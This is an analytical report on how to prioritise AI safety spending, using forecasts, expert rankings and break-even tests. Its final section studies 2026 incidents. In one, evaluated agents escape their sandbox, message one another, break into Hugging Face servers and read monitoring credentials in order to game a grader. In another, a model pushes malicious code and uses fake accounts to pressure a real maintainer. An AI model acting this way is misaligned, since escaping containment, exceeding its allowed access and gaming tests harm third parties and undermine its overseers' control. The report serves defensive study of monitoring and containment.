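They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways. Insurers have data on thousands of similar car accidents. Astronomers have observed many small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory, so they must rely on their own judgment. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while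 a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the other is better would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. A forecaster who puts a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, overstating it 10,000-fold, can therefore still have an excellent record.

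They also give two reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is better off guessing high.

Waiting will not quickly show which epidemic forecast is right. Ten years without a human-caused epidemic would only slightly favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5%, because the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

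Their main concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts open-weight models places large burdens on people who may reasonably doubt the danger, and it owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. They don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. On this view, a developer could use the study to set the budget for its classifiers, but a government could not use it to justify banning open-weight models. This would significantly limit how the study could be used, because both parts of its package depend on new laws.

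### Estimating the parts

One reply is that some parts of the event are familiar, even if nobody has seen the whole. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group in six parts: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the police and other defences, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

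Righetti then supposes that AI lets another 10% of science and engineering graduates make viruses as complex as influenza, and helps attackers produce workable plans. The table gives the central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without this help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
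| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that those who become capable are less likely to attack. Each year, about 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus, compared with 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates, or 0.06 in a million with AI's help.

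Breaking the event into parts partly answers the objection. Governments can count graduates, and a trial like Active Site's can measure how many of them succeed in a laboratory. But there is hardly any evidence on how many would want to start an epidemic, and if the true share is a tenth of Righetti's figure, the risk is also a tenth of the model's estimate. The model still depends on a guess about that share, but critics can see where the guess enters the calculation.

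Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave fairly similar figures, with the yearly risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report they reviewed already contained Righetti's estimates, which weakens the support their figures provide. Righetti was also an author of the larger forecasting study, so the two sets of results are not independent.

Even a very unreliable estimate can settle some decisions. Righetti equates 12,000 additional deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate, the 850 lives that the package of safeguards would save each year are worth about $7 billion. If the experts overstated the benefit a hundredfold, the package would still be worth about $70 million a year. Even then, if screening provided a fifth of the benefit, it would be worth about $14 million a year, which would justify a cost of $10 million. But a ban on open-weight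 models that cost the economy $2 billion a year would be worthwhile only if the forecasts were roughly right.

An error that inflates all the biological estimates equally doesn't change the ranking of biological safeguards, but it distorts comparisons with other dangers, such as ransomware, where losses are common enough to check the estimates. A funder who trusted both sets of estimates equally could move money away from a problem like ransomware because the biological risk was exaggerated.

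### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn shares the concern about single probabilities but wants experts to give more numbers. For the die with three hidden sides, Lohn divides a total of 1 into evidence for a star (1/6), evidence against (2/6) and ignorance (3/6).

Belief (1/6) is the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility (4/6) is that evidence plus the ignorance. Dividing the evidence for the claim by all the evidence, leaving out the ignorance, gives a probability of 1/3. The same calculation gives 0.25 both for an expert with firm evidence about an AI catastrophe and for one with hardly any.

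| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with firm evidence | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with hardly any evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The probability in the bottom row counts a quarter of the expert's ignorance as danger, because a quarter of the very little evidence available points to danger. One more small finding could change the probability completely. Lohn therefore suggests that policymakers keep asking for the probability but also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for the harm and how strong it is against.

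Analysts can also discount an expert they do not fully trust. In Lohn's example, an expert is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain there will be none. If the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, those figures fall to 6% and 24%, and the other 70% becomes ignorance. The probability is still 20%, but Plausibility rises from 20% to 76%. An analyst might apply a similar discount to the virologists who misjudged the laboratory trial, though one trial is little evidence for deciding how large the discount should be.

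### What this changes when choosing safeguards

Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally priced safeguards, each of which would completely prevent a different $1 billion harm. The expert with firm evidence puts the probability of one harm at 0.25, and the expert with hardly any evidence gives the same probability for the other. Each safeguard therefore has an expected value of $250 million, and the government has no reason to prefer either.

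The two safeguards are no longer equal in value when measured by Belief or Plausibility. The safeguard against the well-understood harm is worth $250 million under both measures, while the other is worth only $1 million under Belief but $997 million under Plausibility. A government that wants good evidence before it spends would choose the first, and one that applies the worst-case rule would choose the second.

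The same questions could help assess the package of safeguards in the biological study. Anthropic's disclosure provides evidence both for and against model safeguards, because the classifiers restricted two of the projects but one platform adapted by sending its requests elsewhere. An official who asked separately about screening might get a similar estimate of its benefit, based on much less knowledge or much more. The 0.4% figure does not show which.

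Lohn's method includes no rule for whether the government should act on Belief or on Plausibility. Plausibility is close to one for almost any danger that nobody has studied, so a government that relied on it could pay for protection against the dangers it understood least.

Combining experts' judgments creates another problem. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses.

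Those rules assume that each expert brings independent evidence. If 46 experts each had a Belief of 0.3% and no evidence against, the rules would give a combined Belief of about 13%. That figure would be absurd if all 46 had read the same few papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging, but an analyst still has to judge how much of it they share.

Lohn accepts that nobody knows whether people can judge Belief and Plausibility more accurately than probability, and says that the main aim is to communicate risk better. For biological attacks, the two extra questions would at least help direct research. Another laboratory trial with current models could replace some of the ignorance about novices with evidence, though it would not show how many people want to start an epidemic. Parry and colleagues' forecasters have already said how much various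 results would change their forecasts.

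## Dividing research money: expert rankings and a break-even test

Another laboratory trial would compete for money with hundreds of other research projects, most of them unrelated to biology. Funders who face such choices often ask experts for a ranking. Since 2025, researchers have had experts rank risks, research areas and security measures, and the resulting lists imply rather different priorities.

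### Ranking 24 risks

The largest exercise was a three-round Delphi study of AI risks, part of an AI risk project at MIT. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran it with 272 experts from around the world in late 2025 and reported it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study covered 24 risks drawn from an earlier review, which had found 1,725 risks in 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 groups.

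For each risk, the experts judged the likelihood of each of five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts answered once assuming that nobody would add new protections against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies would adopt "pragmatic mitigations". The table gives the four risks with the highest average severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

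| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new protections | Chance with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | Above 10% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 5–10% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | Above 10% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | Above 10% |

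False information came fifth. Without new protections, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With them, only five remained above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and three of the risks in the table.

The order of the top four means very little because their severity scores are within 0.02 of one another. The last column is more useful to a funder because it shows the reduction in risk they would be paying for. New protections would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by at least 6.6 percentage points, while the chance of one from dangerous capabilities might fall by 11 points or by hardly any. As in the biological study, these reductions are for a whole package of protections.

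The probabilities are also surprisingly high. Even with new protections, the experts put all 24 risks above 5%. The risks aren't independent, since an AI model that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If they were, there would be at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. By comparison, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years. The weapons category is much broader than that, but part of the gap may arise because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a minority of high estimates can pull up. If 90 experts said 2% and ten said 90%, the mean would be almost 11% and the median 2%.

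Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and that small changes in the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. In their summary of the scale, the "severe" level covers losses of up to $10 billion and the "catastrophic" level starts at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion would have had to choose between them. The scale also had no category for harm to AI systems themselves, and several experts said their ratings of that risk reflected confusion about the question.

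The experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable to the risks, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing them to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore spend too little on safety research, which is a common argument for public funding.

### Rating 105 areas of research

A funder with a list of risks still needs to know which research would reduce them. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area.

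The statement about importance was that solving an area's main problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The statement about tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get each area's "promise", out of a maximum of 25.

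| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
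| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about improving tests for dangerous capabilities. Another eight areas scored well on importance but not on tractability. Some of these covered how models work internally, such as finding information that a model has learned but does not output. The rest were security engineering, including access control and protecting the supply chain. O'Brien and colleagues recommend funding tests, oversight tools and experiments with groups of AI agents over the first two years, and larger security programmes over two to five years.

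The samples behind these scores are tiny. Of 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, and each area got about five assessments on average. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third place, and a 3 would have put it fifth at best. O'Brien and colleagues left out areas with two or fewer ratings and say that readers should treat the results as directional.

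Most of the experts were also rating their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues first invited the lead researchers behind important publications in each area, and respondents chose the categories they knew. This makes sense, since an outsider may not know what $10 million would achieve. But people tend to choose fields they think matter, and may hope that funders agree. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both scales. Because different people rated different areas, one generous group could push its own field up the list.

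A less obvious problem with the scoring rule is that an expert's agreement that a solution would significantly reduce harm doesn't measure how much harm it would prevent. Suppose that spending $10 million has a 20% chance of solving a problem in one area, which would prevent $10 billion of harm, and an 80% chance of solving one in another area, which would prevent $1 billion. The first project is worth an expected $2 billion and the second $800 million. An expert might strongly agree that both solutions would significantly reduce harm, and give each a 5 for importance. If the same expert gave the projects 2 and 4 for tractability, their promise scores would be 10 and 20, ranking the less valuable project first.

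Cox's objection to scoring defences one at a time also applies to rating each area separately. A funder might have enough money to pay for only two of three projects. Two are tests that would each prevent $50 million of harm alone, and the third is a security tool that would prevent $40 million. If both tests mostly caught the same dangerous models, together they might prevent only $60 million. Either test and the tool would prevent $90 million, so the funder should choose that combination even though the tool has the lowest rating.

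### Importance and cost-effectiveness

In 2026 RAND and Irregular, an AI security company, published an agenda for the field with contributors from other organisations. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 experts from leading AI developers, industry, government and universities informed the work. The agenda covers policy, cooperation between governments and companies, security engineering, and the control of AI agents that face attack. It has two top-ten lists, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness, rather than a single score like "promise".

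The most cost-effective priorities are basic things the field lacks, such as shared resources, common procedures for assessing security, and practices for responding to incidents. The most important ones tend to be much larger, including partnerships between developers, security organisations and government, and research that would let companies widely adopt confidential computing, which protects a model's weights while a chip is using them. Irregular adds that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out, and that no single organisation could take on all of them.

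An example with invented numbers shows why the two lists differ. A shared guide to handling security incidents costs $2 million and prevents $40 million of harm, or $20 for every dollar spent. Making confidential computing practical across the industry costs $500 million and prevents $3 billion of harm, or $6 for every dollar. The computing project prevents 75 times as much harm in total, but the guide prevents more per dollar. If the computing project had only a one in three chance of working, its expected return would fall to $2 for every dollar, although success would still prevent $3 billion of harm.

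Which list to follow depends partly on the size of the budget. A foundation with $10 million could afford the guide but not the computing project. If a government with exactly $500 million started at the top of the cost-effectiveness list, it would buy the guide and could then no longer afford the whole computing project. It would prevent $40 million of harm instead of $3 billion. With another $2 million it could fund both. Projects that are useless until they are finished therefore need separate treatment, and many of the most important security measures seem to be like this.

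The agenda relied on even fewer experts than O'Brien and colleagues did. Some came from the leading developers, which would benefit if governments paid for security that the companies need anyway. These experts may still be right about what is important, but the developers' interest is a reason to ask separately who should pay for it.

### Where the lists disagree

The concentration of power in a few companies or states ranks among the most severe risks in the Delphi study, and the risk remains above 10% even with new protections. A funder who wanted to reduce it would find little to fund among the 105 research areas, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy and social questions. Their list can help funders choose between technical projects, but it provides no evidence that money is better spent on those projects than on competition law.

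The studies also define serious harm differently. An AI accident that killed 500 people would count as severe in the survey of research areas but fall far short of a catastrophe in the Delphi study. Research on common accidents could reasonably do well under one definition and badly under the other.

The most awkward disagreement is about confidential computing. In 2024 RAND listed it among seven security measures that developers could introduce within about a year. O'Brien and colleagues' experts considered it important but doubted that $10 million and two years would achieve much, and the 2026 agenda treats its wide adoption as a problem requiring deep technical research. These views are partly compatible, since one company might protect one model quickly, while protecting models across the industry would need better chips and software. But a funder who read only the 2024 list would expect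 a quick result, whereas the two later sources would lead them to plan for years of work.

The three groups of experts agree to some extent about testing. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks rank near the top of the list of risks, and tests for them rank near the top of the list of research areas. Common assessment procedures are also among the agenda's most cost-effective priorities. This agreement is encouraging, though the groups probably share much of their evidence.

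### A break-even test for $10 billion

These rankings compare options but don't establish whether any of them is worth the money. RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026) addressed that question for a $10 billion national research programme. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), the study used break-even analysis to test whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

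Such a programme would be enormous by current standards. Ten billion dollars is a thousand times the annual allocation of the US government's centre for testing AI models. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Break-even analysis is a cost-benefit calculation done in reverse. Officials start from the price of a measure and work out what the other figures would have to be to justify it. In the earlier example, an upgrade to SL4 was worth buying if the chance of an attempted theft was above 8% a year.

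The figures in this example are invented and are not RAND's. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 2% chance of happening during the years in which the programme's results would be useful. The expected loss is 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion. To break even, the $10 billion programme would have to halve the chance of disaster, from 2% to 1%. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates.

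| Chance of the disaster | Share of the risk to remove if it costs $100 billion | If it costs $1 trillion | If it costs $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | Cannot break even | 50% | 5% |
| 0.2% | Cannot break even | Cannot break even | 50% |

In three of the nine cases, the programme could not repay its cost even if it eliminated the risk. A programme that halved the risk would at least break even in the other six, but one that cut it by 5% would do so in only three. The chance of disaster varies a hundredfold down each column, so officials who thought a disaster would cost $10 trillion could disagree widely about its probability and still support the programme. This is the test's main attraction when threats are uncertain. But the officials would also have to agree on what research can achieve, and the three expert exercises offer very little evidence on that.

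Delay makes the test harder to pass. If the government treats money as worth 3% less for each year it has to wait, a loss avoided in ten years counts for about three-quarters as much as the same loss avoided today. The programme would then have to prevent about a third more harm to break even.

### Small accidents and extinction

The programme might also pay for itself without preventing any disaster. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become routine as companies put AI agents into systems that are already complex and closely connected. Jackson cites earlier RAND work describing plausible incidents that cost from millions to billions of dollars. None would be a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel out much of AI's benefit.

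Suppose such incidents cost the country $50 billion a year, or $500 billion over ten years. A $10 billion programme would break even by preventing 2% of them. This is a more convincing way to pass the test, because officials can count common incidents and later check whether their number fell.

The other extreme is the possibility that AI kills everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of economic output per head. A risk of that size spread over two decades could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending worked. Most versions of Jones's model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight given to future generations. Stanford GSB (2026) puts that share at over $310 billion a year for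 the United States, so $10 billion would cover less than two weeks of it. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, though the research came before the move, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*

The case for preventing catastrophes is easier for a government to accept if it leaves out future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that one common argument for protecting the far future would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not impose. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preventing catastrophes without that argument.

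If a life is valued at $10 million, however, the break-even point is almost too easy to reach. A $10 billion programme has to save an expected 1,000 lives. There are roughly 340 million Americans, so it would be enough to cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9997%, a reduction of three in a million. No experiment or forecast could detect so small a change. Almost any safety project, including a poor one, would pass if its supporters could describe some way it might prevent extinction. The result helps rebut the claim that $10 billion is an absurd sum to spend on AI safety, but it is not evidence that a particular programme would work.

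### Two measures that both pass

A measure can pass the break-even test without being the best use of the money. Suppose a country expects to lose $1 trillion to AI accidents and attacks. To break even, a $10 billion research programme would have to prevent 1% of those losses, and a $1 billion programme of backups and emergency planning 0.1%. Suppose also that officials are confident both would do better than that.

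Officials still can't say which measure should come first. If research would prevent 5% of the losses and backups 0.2%, each dollar spent on research would save $5 and each dollar spent on backups $2. If research would prevent 2% and backups 1%, the figures would be $2 and $10. Both measures pass the break-even test in either case, but their ranking reverses. Backups have the lower break-even point only because they cost less, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. To rank the two, officials would need to estimate how much each would achieve, which break-even analysis had let them avoid.

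The same difficulty arises within the programme. If the first $2 billion went to the best projects and prevented $25 billion of harm, while the other $8 billion prevented only $1 billion, the whole programme would pass the break-even test, but the government should still stop after the first $2 billion. It could discover this only by testing each part of the budget separately, and even those results might mislead if the parts depend on one another.

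O'Brien and colleagues' rankings would give limited help in dividing the money, because their experts judged what an extra $10 million could do in each area. If $10 billion were shared equally among all 105 areas, each would get about $95 million. If a well-rated area has only a handful of researchers, they might be unable to spend that much sensibly, but the same amount might be enough to make real progress in some of the eight areas that the experts thought important but out of reach.

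## The OpenAI breach of July 2026: changing priorities after a failure

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI rearranged its safety work in the second half of the year as a result.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the breach. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well several models could attack software. Each AI agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct access to the internet. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that OpenAI let the sandboxes contact. They also used the service to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

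The agents were looking for answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July.

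Most of the agents had already worked out the answers from public code. They continued the intrusion because the same code suggested that the grader also checked how they had solved each task. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

### What OpenAI had relied on

OpenAI already had better safeguards, but it used none of them in the tests that led to the breach. When customers used its models, classifiers blocked dangerous requests, the models had standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model could review risky actions. OpenAI also monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work.

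OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, since a developer can't find out the most a model can do while a filter is blocking its attempts. But this left the sandbox as the main protection. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and its choice of safeguards makes sense only if it assumed the sandbox would hold. Its strongest protections were for released models, which strangers could misuse. It seems to have put much less weight on the possibility that a model under test might itself attack.

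Some of the missing protection would have been easy to add. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The choice of tasks mattered too. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Leaving out the unsolved tasks would have taken almost no effort and might have prevented much of the trouble, but it would have made the test less informative about the strongest models, because a task that no model has solved may still be solvable. OpenAI has chosen instead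 to reward models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping.

The breach shows that an evaluation can cause the kind of harm it is supposed to predict, so its cost should include the expected harm. In the earlier example of a developer choosing between monitoring and weight security, a perfect test of uplift was worth up to $17.5 million at even odds. Suppose running the test carries a 4% chance of an escape that does $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so the developer should not run the test. If $2 million of extra containment cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected damage would fall to $2.5 million, and the test would be worth running as long as its other costs were below $13 million.

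### Pauses, monitoring and a way to stop

OpenAI first responded by stopping work. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model that had led the intrusion. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold after that. Many other jobs had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, and it moved safety and alignment research first.

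OpenAI also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It estimated that this would add 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The breach was only part of the reason for these changes. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, its next family of models, might reach the highest capability threshold for cyberattacks in its safety framework. OpenAI applied the strictest controls to Astra, and would probably have introduced some of them even without the breach.

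On 20 September a model in training got out by a different route. It sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to the Japanese-language 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

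OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system for stopping jobs that the company introduced in November. Every research job needs the system's permission before a model can produce more output. Output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and it also stops if Control Room itself fails. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the check is in the software that runs the models because researchers change the code for individual jobs too often for OpenAI to rely on an off switch there.

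OpenAI is trying to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but they are probably only a small part of the delay. A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If detection took 15 minutes, as in September, a harmful job could run for about 46 minutes, and removing the 35 seconds would shorten that by about 1%. Detecting the problem faster or allowing less time for the decision would help much more.

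The company also wants a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence about an activity's risk, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Raj reports that every research job involving agents must already have an approved safety case. The requirement could catch dangers that a capability threshold would miss, because researchers have to explain why the whole setup is safe, including the sandbox and the monitoring. But a safety case written in June, before the breach, would probably have included the claim that the sandbox had passed its tests.

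OpenAI has described the burden of these changes mainly as engineering work and delay. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. By contrast, Anthropic, its closest rival, argued in August that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI had relied on a similar condition before July.

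### Four layers at three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, organises the company's protections into four layers. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Security, including sandboxing, limits what the model can reach. Blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring lets staff notice and investigate whatever gets through. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses.

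The weight on each layer changes as a model moves from research to release. This table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections | What makes the stage risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In sandboxes, with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring | Safety training is unfinished, and thousands of agents may work together |
| Internal use | Outside the sandbox, with access to the internet, staff messages and source code | Alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring | The model's actions directly affect OpenAI's own systems |
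| Release | With many customers, on many kinds of task | Alignment, blocking safeguards and later investigation | Some users try to make the model do harm |

This way of prioritising doesn't require an estimate of how likely a model is to misbehave. At each stage, OpenAI puts most weight on the protections it can rely on. In research it can't yet rely on alignment, so it relies on containment. Once staff want the model to do real work, strict containment would make it much less useful, so the other protections have to make up for weaker containment.

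The table doesn't show how much to spend on each stage. Internal use looks like the most exposed of the three stages, because the model has left the sandbox and can reach the company's source code, but outside users have not yet had a chance to find its faults. OpenAI does require alignment tests before a model gets this access.

### Layers with a common weakness

Several layers protect better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their failures are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they miss exactly the same actions, together they still miss 10%.

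Real layers are usually somewhere in between. Suppose a single weakness defeats both layers in 5% of cases, and their remaining misses are independent. Each layer still misses 10% of cases overall, and both miss about 5.3%. Halving each layer's separate misses would reduce this only to about 5.1%, whereas removing the common weakness would reduce it to about 0.3%. Testing each layer alone could show the same 10% miss rate with or without a common weakness, so a company that relied on those tests could easily spend its money on the wrong improvement.

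The July breach exposed common weaknesses of this kind. Agents could both communicate and reach the internet through the same internal service, so flaws in that service breached two barriers at once. According to Axios, the secrets the agents could read included sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder who learned how to use them might have been able to interfere with monitoring as well as containment.

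In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that companies should never assume any single control is fully robust, and should use overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks. It is putting one network barrier around each sandbox and a separate one around the larger group of computers, so that a flaw in the first should not open the second.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. This is a sensible use of models that are good at finding flaws. But if the attackers and the testers are similar models, both may overlook the same flaw, which would then go unfixed. Here, the fact that attackers had missed it too would be reassuring only until a newer model could see it.

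### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure with a different cause. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

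In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that unusual network traffic led AISI to discover the activity on 28 July. AISI contained the incident within about an hour.

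Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests, and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. The agents therefore had not escaped from anything. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. Unlike OpenAI, which had relied on the sandbox, AISI had in effect relied on the models to stay within the task.

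AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations in October. AISI replayed the incident with a summary of the work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not reduce the rate of attacks. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether attacking would be harmful, it often agreed but still went ahead. In its reasoning, it often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

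That finding matters for layered protection because one error could defeat both alignment and monitoring, two of the main layers OpenAI relies on for internal use. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports AISI's warning that flawed reasoning can make harmful actions look harmless to anyone monitoring it. A model that wrongly concludes its target is simulated may attack, and a monitor that reads only its reasoning may accept the same mistake. OpenAI's monitors also examine a model's actions and internal activity, which should help. The agents in the OpenAI breach were often explicit about what they were doing, so monitors that work well on records of that breach may do worse with a model like Mythos 5.

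Newer models did better. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic restarted models from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two investigations differ on the reason. Training may have improved, or newer models may recognise tests more often. If training made the difference, spending more on alignment looks worthwhile. But if the models merely recognised the test, their lower rates are little evidence of how they behave in real use, and containment is still just as necessary.

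AISI changed its tests before settling this. AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. It no longer enables internet access by default, and Thubron reports that it is adding live monitoring and checks that each challenge can be solved by the intended route. The two organisations ended up with much the same measures despite starting from opposite assumptions.

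### What one incident should change

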